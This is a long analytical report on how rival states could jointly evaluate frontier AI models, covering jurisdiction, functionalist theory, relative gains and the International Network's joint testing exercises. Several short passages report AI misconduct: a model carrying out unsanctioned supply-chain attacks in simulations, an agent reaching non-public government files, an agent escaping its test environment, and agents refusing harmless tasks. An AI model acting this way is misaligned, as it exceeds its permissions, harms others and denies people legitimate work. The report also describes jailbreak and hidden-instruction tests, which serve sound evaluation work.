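# Joint AI Safety Evaluation Between States That Dispute Sovereignty and Control

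## What joint AI evaluation is and what states dispute

A joint AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an advanced AI model that two or more states run together, or whose methods and results they share. Testers examine what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Governments usually give the work to an AI safety institute, a government-backed office that tests advanced models, whatever its official name. Britain's is the AI Security Institute and America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A joint evaluation body is a standing arrangement between states for such evaluations. One already exists, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, in July. Its ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China.

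Many governments want something stronger. In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint initiative of Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states once a model crosses some threshold of capability. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch, according to the Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The absence of the United States and China matters most because they are best placed to open frontier models, the most capable ones, to outsiders. Most developers of these models are based in those two countries, according to Biometric Update's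 *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

The states that would have to cooperate disagree about borders and recognition, which state's laws apply to which companies, and who should decide what to do when a test finds something alarming. Whether they can still test models together depends on what a test requires of them.

### What an evaluation tests and what it needs

An evaluation starts from a question about a model, such as whether it could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The International Network advises evaluators to define in advance exactly which ability they want to measure, choose tasks that measure it, and fix a protocol for wording prompts, querying the model and scoring its answers. A second language model often does the grading. Elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance out of it, leaves the most room for honest disagreement.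 A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the prompt was clumsy, or because it refused. Two competent teams can therefore give one model the same tasks and report different scores. The Network advises evaluators to keep the scoring identical across models and let the prompting vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best.

Evaluators test more than capability. In safeguard testing, or red-teaming, they attack the model's protections to see whether a hostile user could get past them. In agentic tests, they give the model tools and a long task. A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only, for example, an internet search. Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. In September 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned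 supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute's first two years of work covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

How much the evaluators can learn depends on what the developer lets them touch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model by depth:

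- With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the answers, in some cases with the safety filters switched off.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and the chance to train the model further on data the evaluators choose.
- White-box access opens the model's internal states in full and lets evaluators change them.

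White-box access comes close to possession of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model. But evaluators can have white-box access without holding the weights, by working through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Besides querying a model, evaluators want internal documents that describe its training data, how the company will configure it for customers, what the company's own tests found, and how its filters work. Without these documents, a tester may be unable to tell whether a model cannot answer a dangerous question or has instructions not to. Evaluators also want enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the British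 institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access to a model makes an evaluation more thorough, but it also makes a leak more damaging. Evaluators who can only send queries may miss a dangerous ability, while those who see the probabilities behind each word can work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. This risk is much harder to manage between rival governments than between a developer and a private testing firm, which can használ contracts and security staff, because a rigorous evaluation requires roughly the access an intelligence service would want. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists exploitation by state-sponsored actors among the risks, but it covers only companies and independent researchers as evaluators, so its severity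 ratings do not apply to a team employed by a foreign government.

The best-documented use of evaluation results is to help developers fix safety problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites British and American tests before release that found such problems, which the developers then addressed. Governments also publish results to inform the public, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds oversight and decisions about deployment as uses. Some results also serve national rivalry. Hurel and colleagues note that since 2025 the American centre's mandate has included assessing adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and malign foreign influence.

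Evaluation is also different from verification. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true. A joint body could be good at evaluation without taking any part in verification.

### Sovereignty and the three kinds of jurisdiction

Sovereignty is a state's claim to supreme authority over a territory and what happens there. Jurisdiction is the narrower legal power to make rules, judge cases or enforce decisions. A state usually has both in the same territory, but they can be held by different states. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) gives the example of land that one state leases from another, where the tenant may exercise powers much like a territorial government's, within the terms of the lease. Separating the two is useful to states that want to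 share a facility without agreeing on who has sovereignty over the site.

Lawyers divide jurisdiction by what the state is doing. Legislative jurisdiction is the power to set rules. Judicial jurisdiction is the power to decide whether someone has broken them and what the consequences are. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to impose those consequences by force, for example by seizing property. A state may hold one of these without the others, as can happen with an ordinary AI model. Suppose a company based in state A trains a model there, runs it on rented servers in state B, and sells it to customers in state C.

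| State | Making rules | Judging | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (seat and training) | For the company everywhere, as its national, and for the laboratory | Can try the company in its own courts | Can order staff to act and seize the weights at the laboratory |
| B (servers) | For the data centre and what runs in it | Can hear cases about conduct there | Can enter the data centre and switch the servers off |
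| C (customers) | For sales and use at home, and arguably for conduct abroad that does harm at home | Can hear a claim by an injured resident | Can block the service and seize local assets, but needs consent to act in A or B |

All three states may have a lawful interest in the model at the same time. Oxman calls this concurrent jurisdiction and treats it as an ordinary feature of the system, since territory, nationality and harmful effects are alternative grounds and several states can each meet at least one. "State A" may also be more than one state, because some legal systems assign a company to the state where it is incorporated and others to the state where it has its seat, and for some purposes a state may claim authority because the controlling owners live there. In this report, a home state is any state whose law can compel the developer of a model, and the host state is the one on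 whose territory a shared facility is located or a test takes place.

Most of the friction concerns state C. The classic authority is the Lotus case of 1927, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a state may punish conduct abroad that causes injury on its own territory. Oxman observes that the injury there was physical, and that states quarrel far more when the effects are economic or come from the spread of information. AI models will produce many effects of both these kinds, and testing them can too. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health-statistics portal. According to Biometric Update, this was one of several incidents that occurred while companies were testing their systems. A later government review found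 that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. But an American company's test had still reached an Australian government system, and states base claims to regulate conduct abroad on facts of this kind.

Scholars disagree about whether judging deserves its own category of jurisdiction, as Opinio Juris' *Is Adjudicatory Jurisdiction a Category of Public International Law?* (2018) shows. Parrish argues that international law constrains a state whatever form its power takes. Dodge and his co-authors read the Lotus decision as making enforcement strictly territorial while leaving rule-making and judging largely free. They think international law has since developed limits on rule-making but none on judging. For evaluation, the answer matters little in most cases, because testing seldom leads to a courtroom. It would matter if a court in C ordered the company to hand over its internal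 test reports from A. Oxman notes that other states have protested on grounds of sovereignty when courts tried to compel foreigners to produce evidence.

State C can pass any testing law, but enforcing it requires giving evaluators access to the model, which only the developer or the state where the model is physically located can grant. C can refuse to let the model into its market, and that threat may well persuade a company that wants customers there. But C cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in State A without A's consent. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals from the Institute for Law and AI, lists this kind of unilateral regulation with foreign reach as one alternative to creating a new institution, so states are likely to fall back on it if a joint body fails.

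### Disputes over status, control and consequences

A dispute over status or territory is about who counts as a state or which state a place belongs to. The best-known example is Taiwan, which governs itself and which Beijing claims. Such a dispute is not about AI itself, but in an evaluation body it affects administrative details such as the name on a seat, the signature on an agreement and the address of a laboratory. The International Network has so far made at least one exception to strict statehood, since the European Union is a member alongside France, one of its own member states. The European Union's status, however, is not contested.

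A dispute over control is about who may compel the developer or withhold the model. Even friendly governments can have such disputes. In June 2026 the American government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. As Biometric Update describes the order, it was based on foreign nationality, not on any territorial dispute between the United States and the foreigner's government. Unlike a territorial dispute, a dispute over control also depends on the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and test them and no one can recall them, so there is little left to withhold.

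A dispute over consequences is about who may act on a finding. Suppose a joint team reports that a model can plan a serious cyberattack. The developer could delay the release, A could forbid it, C could block the model at its border, or the joint body could publish the finding and leave the rest to others. Biometric Update names two questions that any UN convention on the subject would leave open, which are whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluation and whether an international body would have enforcement powers or leave enforcement to governments. The International Network has avoided this issue, and its guide explains how to run a test but expressly leaves out the interpretation of results. The guide is a technical manual with a narrow scope, so the omission doesn't imply that members disagree about interpretation. It does show that ten members can agree on how to measure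 something without first agreeing on what anyone must do about the score.

How much this dispute affects the body depends on the body's design. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues distinguished building a scientific consensus from setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. They expected a consensus-building commission to struggle with politicisation, and a standard-setting organisation to struggle to get states to join. They thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, but allowed that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

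### Settling a dispute, setting it aside, or presupposing the answer

States settle a dispute when they reach a binding answer, either by agreement or through the ruling of a court they accept. They can instead set the dispute aside and cooperate under a without-prejudice clause, a treaty term under which cooperation neither strengthens nor weakens any party's legal claim.

States can also do neither and build an institution whose rules only make sense if one side is right. For example, A and B might share a test laboratory on land they both claim. Its founding agreement never mentions the border, but its staff rules say that A's police will investigate any theft of model weights and A's courts will try the thief. By agreeing to these rules, B accepts in practice that A has the right to enforce the law and try cases there. The same can happen with control. If the institution requests each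 model from the developer's home government, members that follow this procedure treat that government as entitled to refuse. Asking the developer directly instead implies that the government's permission is unnecessary. A member might agree to either procedure without noticing that it implies a position on sovereignty.

A without-prejudice clause does not by itself settle who will arrest a thief at a laboratory on land that states A and B both claim. The parties also need a working rule that A's police will act inside the fence, for the laboratory's purposes only, and that B's claim to the land is unchanged. This is possible because states can divide jurisdiction while sovereignty stays in dispute. Whether B can accept the arrangement is a political question, and B may reasonably suspect that twenty years of policing by A will strengthen A's claim, whatever the clause says.

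To work, a joint evaluation body must at least get enough access to support the claim it is testing, produce a result that members on both sides of a dispute accept as honest, and deliver that result to someone who can act on it. A dispute can wait if the body can do all of this whichever side is right. If any step would stall without an answer, the states must settle the dispute first, at least for the purposes of the test. Functionalism, the theory that states can cooperate on a technical task before they settle their political disputes, implies that many disputes can wait. A border dispute seems harmless when the evaluators query a model from their own offices and the servers are on undisputed territory. A dispute over control seems much more serious, because a government that thinks it has the right to withhold the model can stop the test before it begins.

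## Whether technical cooperation can precede political settlement

The best-known case for cooperating first and settling political disputes later is *A Working Peace System* (1943), a pamphlet by the political scientist David Mitrany. The League of Nations had failed to keep the peace, and many British and American intellectuals wanted to replace it with a world or regional federation. Mitrany thought a federation would repeat the League's mistake, because it too would start from a constitution and hope that cooperation followed.

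### Mitrany's argument

Rosenboim (2013) explains in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* that Mitrany believed a system of legal pacts was bound to fail because states cared more about their immediate interests than about enforcing the pacts. Federation did not remove this problem, because neighbouring states might have few interests in common, and a union of democracies could break up if one member changed its political system.

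His next premise was that people on both sides of a frontier share some needs, such as transport and currency exchange, that experts can identify these needs, and that no state can meet them alone. He concluded that an agency should get its authority from its task, and that its powers should end where the task ends. A continent's railways could have one authority, because the rails stop at the coast, while aviation needed one that covered a much wider area. Members of a railway authority need to agree about track and timetables, but not about who owns a border province.

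Mitrany's favourite example was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the American Congress created in 1933 to control floods and generate power in a river basin that covers parts of seven states, without changing any state's borders. The seven states already had a federal government above them and a supreme court that could rule on their disputes with the agency. The example therefore offers less support than it seems to for cooperation between two countries that dispute a river, since they have neither.

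Mitrany's last step was to predict that frontiers would matter less and less as such agencies multiplied and people came to rely on their services. Rosenboim stresses that he expected states to survive and remain sovereign over their territory, with a network of agencies working alongside them. The economist Barbara Wootton agreed with Mitrany that science could identify needs across borders, but she wanted a federal planning agency to direct national economies, which he thought impractical and undesirable.

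A joint AI evaluation body needs only the modest part of this argument, because it can succeed without making any frontier meaningless as long as its members can carry out the task. But Mitrany chose favourable tasks. He thought the state was too weak to provide for its citizens' welfare and too powerful in war and propaganda, and he wanted the new agencies to work on social and economic needs. AI testing involves both welfare and war. Testing whether a model gives patients bad medical advice is close to the kind of service he had in mind, but testing whether it can plan a cyberattack is closer to war.

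Mitrany also expected companies to play a part. In the year the pamphlet appeared, he became political adviser to Unilever, the multinational. He expected public bodies to first borrow working methods from private business and then, once reformed, to regulate it. This part of the theory is relevant to governments that test AI, since private developers hold the models and know the most about them.

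### Who pushes cooperation further

Functionalist theory did not explain why a government that recognised a common need would act on it. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) told his audience, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, tried to supply an explanation in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six states placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority.

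Haas doubted that anyone could separate technical work from politics. A decision about steel prices is political because it makes some firms richer and puts some miners out of work. He focused on who gained from the common authority and what they did next. Producers and trade unions that benefited asked for more of it, and officials at the centre had their own reasons to propose more. West Germany's Social Democrats opposed the European Coal and Steel Community at first but supported further integration within a few years. This process is called spill-over, which the encyclopedia entry *International Integration* defines as the growth of a central institution's powers and tasks in response to changing demands from interest groups, parties and bureaucracies.

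In Mitrany's version of the theory, a shared need might be enough for cooperation to grow. Haas's revision also requires an organised group that wants it to grow, and without one, cooperation stays where it is or shrinks. A leader with other aims can also obstruct it. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew France from the European Community's ministerial meetings for about half a year in a dispute over the Community's powers, and Haas later conceded that he had underestimated such leaders.

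In AI evaluation, the obvious groups to push for cooperation are developers who want one government's test to count in several markets, and staff at the national institutes, whose work gets easier when partners share methods. But interest groups and officials can also oppose cooperation. Intelligence and defence ministries, for example, have good reasons to keep foreign evaluators away from the most capable models. Haas's mechanism therefore predicts growth in some kinds of testing and resistance in others, depending on which officials control access.

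### Where security begins

In *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), Stanley Hoffmann argued that spill-over has a limit. In matters of welfare, which he called low politics, governments will often accept some loss of control in return for a gain. In matters that touch the survival or independence of the state, which he called high politics, they would rather rely on themselves, even if they lose by it, than depend on a joint process whose outcome they cannot control.

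Western Europe in the 1950s provides a good natural experiment. The same six governments founded the Coal and Steel Community, signed a treaty for a common European army in 1952, and agreed on a common market in 1957. Only the army failed, when the French parliament refused to ratify the treaty in 1954. The governments' suspicions of one another were much the same in all three cases, and the main difference was the task.

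Cooperation sometimes spreads from economics to security. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) describes the Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate its members' economies. The community never achieved much in trade, but in 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and many scholars now regard its peacekeeping system as the most effective in Africa. This is a counterexample to a strict reading of Hoffmann, but a limited one, because its members were responding to a war in one of their own countries rather than opening their most sensitive capabilities to a rival.

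Rivals have done something closer to that in nuclear inspection, so security is not an absolute barrier either. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist who thought states mostly pursue power, found Mitrany's approach sensible enough to introduce a new edition of Mitrany's work in 1966.

The harder problem with Hoffmann's distinction is that governments decide what counts as security, and they change their minds. They treat an AI model as a commercial product until they learn that it can break into a power grid, and they often learn this from an evaluation. A joint test might therefore start in low politics and end in high politics because of its result, which would complicate cooperation.

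### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco made the security objection more precise in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Neoliberal institutionalists accepted that states have no government above them but thought international institutions could still help them cooperate, mainly by making cheating harder. Grieco replied that a state may refuse a deal even when nobody intends to break it. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he predicted that a state will stay out, leave, or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains are large.

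He wrote the worth of cooperation to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose that V = 4 and W = 6, so the gap is 2. A state that cares only a little about the gap, with k = 0.5, subtracts 1 and still finds the deal worth 3. A state with k = 3 subtracts 6, gets −2, and walks away from a certain gain of 4 because its rival would get 6. The break-even point is k = 2, where U is exactly zero. More generally, when the rival gains more, cooperation pays only if k is smaller than V divided by (W − V).

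Grieco expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, higher in security than in economic matters, and higher when a state can easily turn the gains into power. All three conditions suggest a high k for the United States and China on frontier AI.

The formula also suggests a remedy: if the rival hands over one unit of its gain, both sides have 5, and U = 5 at any k. Side payments of this kind are common in trade deals, but it is hard to see what the unit would be when the gain is knowledge about a model. Grieco's prediction also depends on what states believe about the gains. Each of two governments could estimate its own gain at 4 and the other's at 6. With k = 3 both would refuse, although they cannot both be right and their gains might in fact be equal.

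Duncan Snidal made the main reply in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but showed that the effect is much weaker when there are more than two competitors or when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma (where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does). Agreeing on a common format for test results is usually not a prisoner's dilemma, since a format is only useful if others use it too.

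Grieco's notation can show why the number of states matters. If a third state, C, stays outside the deal and gains nothing, and our state compares its gain of 4 with its two rivals' average gain of 3, then U = 4 + k, and the deal is worthwhile however much our state cares about gaps. If our state refuses and C takes its place, it gains 0 while its rivals average 5, and U = −5k. When there are several rivals, a state can therefore fall behind by refusing to cooperate.

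How reassuring Snidal's reply is depends on which states governments compare themselves with. Dozens of countries could join a testing body, but if Washington compares itself only with Beijing, the two-state case is the relevant one. Snidal's reply also leaves a weakness in Grieco's account unaddressed, which is that nobody can observe k directly. If an analyst infers a high k from failed cooperation, the formula does not explain the failure. The formula is more useful for comparing different activities between the same two states, because k varies less across them and the gap can vary a lot.

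### Which evaluation activities favour a rival

Sharing a test method is usually the easy case. If two governments agree on how to score answers, report uncertainty or log an agent's actions, both get more reliable results, and neither learns what the other's models can do. Suppose one government gains 4 and its rival gains 5. If k is the weight the first government puts on the gap between those gains, it breaks even at a k of 4, so even a very suspicious government should go ahead. Revealing a capability is harder to justify. If a leading state lets a rival's evaluators test an unreleased model, it may gain only 1 from a second opinion, while the rival gains 5 by learning how far behind it is and what is possible, so the break-even k falls to 0.25. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact size.

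Methods cannot always be separated cleanly from results. An elicitation technique is a method, but a state can use it to make its own models more useful for espionage. Test questions about biological weapons are also a method, but a reader can learn from them which steps the examiners consider hard. The result of a safeguard test can be a prompt that gets past the filters of one country's model, which is useful to anyone who wants to misuse that model.

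*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses the case for cooperation separately in four areas of safety research. It warns that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak sensitive national security information to the partner. It also notes that the United States and China already cooperate in AI research, so states seldom face a choice between full openness and none.

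Some results also have a small gap. When a developer has published a model's weights, a joint test reveals little that a rival could not learn on its own. A report that an agent escaped its test environment may help every developer fix the same flaw, provided it leaves out how capable the agent was. Governments that want to start with the easy cases can therefore cooperate on more than scoring rules, although the tests that matter most for preventing a catastrophe tend to have the largest gap.

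### How international organisations fare once they exist

Theory gives only limited guidance on how often such bodies work. Three groups of studies have measured what happens to international organisations after they open, each in a different way.

Gray studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. For each year, she checked whether each organisation met and whether its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model would predict from their size, distance, language and similar factors. She classed an organisation as alive if it passed both tests, as a "zombie" if it met but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if a standard yearbook did not list it or recorded it as inactive. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These shares pool many years, and an organisation could move between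 categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, whose leaders stopped meeting in 1994 because of conflict among the members, went from zombie to alive in 2013. Two of those members, Algeria and Morocco, are on opposite sides of the dispute over Western Sahara, which makes the union a direct example of a sovereignty dispute stalling economic cooperation.

The factors associated with survival were mostly administrative. Organisations did better when their staff had autonomy and when their headquarters were in a city where good people wanted to live, which Gray measured by the hardship pay the American State Department gives its employees there. The Caribbean Community, for example, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous, and later struggled to recruit senior staff as the city declined. The pattern might also arise because states that expect an organisation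 to fail put it somewhere unattractive and give it no power. Gray doubts that governments would rent a building and hire staff for something they expected to fail, and her models control for how similarly the members vote at the United Nations. These points make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

The result on conflict is more relevant to rivals. Military disputes among members were associated with more zombie organisations and fewer dead ones, so fighting may tend to hollow organisations out without closing them. But the link to zombies is no longer statistically significant once a model includes both autonomy and location. In the separate model for organisational death, the conflict variable drops out, probably because no organisation in that sample was dead in a year when its members clashed. A statistician might reasonably conclude that this evidence is too weak to support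 much. The study also measures success by trade, which has no obvious equivalent in AI testing.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *Death of international organizations* (2020), counted formal endings instead. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Her figure is much higher than Gray's 10% partly because she counted organisations, while Gray's shares also include the years when a doomed organisation was still working. She found that states often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one, and that large organisations with varied members are more likely to survive. In a related study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, she identified outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

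The finding about varied membership is encouraging for a body that wants rivals to join, but an organisation that admits nearly everyone may survive because it requires so little of its members.

A 2019 study by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas covered 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, from a population of 493 international organisations, and found that geopolitics explained them better than domestic nationalism did. States tended to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members, and when others had left. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a 2026 brief by the same authors, draws on a larger dataset of 488 exits since 1914 and describes withdrawals as typically strategic and costly, and often temporary. It appeared two months after a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered the United States to withdraw from a list of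 international organisations.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, are sceptical of any general link between withdrawal and death. The risk rises with the share of members that leave, but an earlier version of the paper reports that the departure of a regional hegemon can prompt reform or bring other countries back. A ten-member AI testing network can continue after losing one member, whereas a two-member body cannot. But if the member that leaves is home to most frontier models, the remaining nine may keep meeting with little left to test. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data would count that network as surviving, although it would be a "zombie" in Gray's terms.

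### The attempts that never began

All of these studies track organisations only from the date they open, so they cannot measure how often rival states considered cooperating and gave up. For example, more than fifty states signed the charter of the International Trade Organization in Havana in 1948, but the American Congress never approved it and the organisation never opened. Ministries must have dropped many other proposals before a charter was written.

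Studying only the joint technical bodies that opened can badly distort estimates of how often such cooperation works. Suppose 100 pairs of rival states each consider setting up a body. In 20 pairs, the dispute is unrelated to the body's task. All 20 set one up, and 15 of the bodies survive. In the other 80 pairs, the dispute concerns the task. Only 4 set one up, and 2 of the bodies survive. A historian who studies the 24 bodies that opened will find that 17 (71%) survived, and may conclude that technical cooperation between rivals usually works. But only 2 of the 80 pairs whose dispute concerns the task ended up with a lasting body.

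Relying on famous cases can make international cooperation look more durable than it is. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones. Analysts looking for precedents will naturally choose the major ones, such as the Antarctic Treaty, because they have the best records and the most history. States also choose which organisations to join. Gray cites scholars who suspect that states join only those that require what they would have done anyway. If they are right, an organisation's long life is evidence that its members agreed, not that it helped them cooperate.

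Surviving institutions are still evidence of how a device works, such as what happened when two members of a body claimed authority over the same person, but not of how likely rivals are to adopt it. Comparing tasks that the same governments accepted and refused helps answer that second question. Six European governments, for example, considered a shared coal authority and a shared army within a few years of each other, and only the coal authority went ahead. AI offers a similar, small comparison. The United States ordered foreign nationals cut off from two Anthropic models only a month before the International Network, of which it is a member, published its guide to testing. A large difference in relative gains would explain why the shared method went ahead while access to the models did not, but a single pair of events cannot show that relative gains were the government's reason.

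## How national AI institutes test models together

The International Network has ten members, no treaty, and no power over developers or its own members. Britain coordinates its work in 2026. The members ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and published reports on each. These reports provide a fairly detailed record of what governments will do together when none has to give up authority.

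### From Seoul to San Diego

Governments agreed to create the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, was its first chair. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single organization, and they proposed tiers of membership, votes for core members and a secretariat.

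The Network's founding text is a mission statement, which Canada's innovation ministry published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In it, the members "plan" and "intend" to cooperate "in line with our mandates" and to share results "as appropriate", so a member can withhold a result without breaking a promise. Because the statement creates no obligations that could affect any state's legal claims, it does not need the without-prejudice clause that a treaty might have needed.

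The Network's original agenda was broader than its current one. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, published a fact sheet on the San Francisco launch (2024) that lists four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. From the start, the United States kept its most sensitive testing in a national body. In the same announcement, it introduced its own taskforce, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, to test models for nuclear, biological, cyber and military capabilities.

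In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, and the Network took its present name, which drops the word "safety". Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the Network had "re-focused its work on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation", and presented this as a way to build trust and help people adopt AI with confidence. The American centre described its own aims differently. It said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as discussions went on.

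Both statements accompanied the same list of agreed testing practices. The two governments could agree that an evaluator should report uncertainty without sharing a common purpose.

### November 2024: one model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions): GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to catch models that invent answers; and MMMLU, which the American team ran in fourteen languages. The other members gave input, but the report doesn't specify what each contributed.

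The members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. They wanted to practise running a test jointly and to see how their methods differed. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores:

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
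| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell to 1.6 points.

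The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, at 9.4 points on the F1 score, which combines how much of a given answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The cause was also different. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Because the teams had chosen different ways to elicit answers, there was no single correct score for them to agree on. They discussed reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies and registering a test's design before running it.

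The institutes resolved their 6.5-point gap by sharing their code and logs, which was easy because the questions and the model were already public. A gap that size could easily look like cheating to rival governments, and logs from a test of an unreleased model's ability to attack computer networks would be far harder to share.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. They chose two more models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan ran their own in Mandarin and Japanese. Another language model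 judged each answer, and institute staff graded the answers by hand in the languages they knew.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Results in languages other than English were usually slightly worse, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages.

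The automated judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, although in four of the ten languages the figure was 5% or less. In many of these disagreements, the model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what a test would require and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

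Each result comes from a single run, and most languages had few graders, so the figures are stronger evidence that automated judging needs human checks than they are for any ranking of languages.

The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, found a problem with a prompt meant to catch a model that would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user would have done nothing wrong. The institute advised that future exercises take regional and cultural context into account. A separate answer key for each state would work for copyright, because each state accepts that the others have their own copyright law, but it would not help with a question about who governs a disputed territory, because each claimant would insist that its answer was right everywhere.

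In the same exercise's cyber security strand, Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public benchmark, and on an internal benchmark that France provided. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 attempts on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The French benchmark is probably the most sensitive thing any member is known to have shared in the three exercises. The United States helped analyse the cyber results, but Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants.

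### July 2025: agents

The third exercise moved on to agentic tests. Nine members took part, not including the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks per language in nine languages. An agent might have to refuse to obtain a fake passport, or ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file. All the tools were simulated, so a mistake could not cause real harm.

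Two agents took the test, one with closed weights. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but an agent could fail without doing anything dangerous, by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools in some tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

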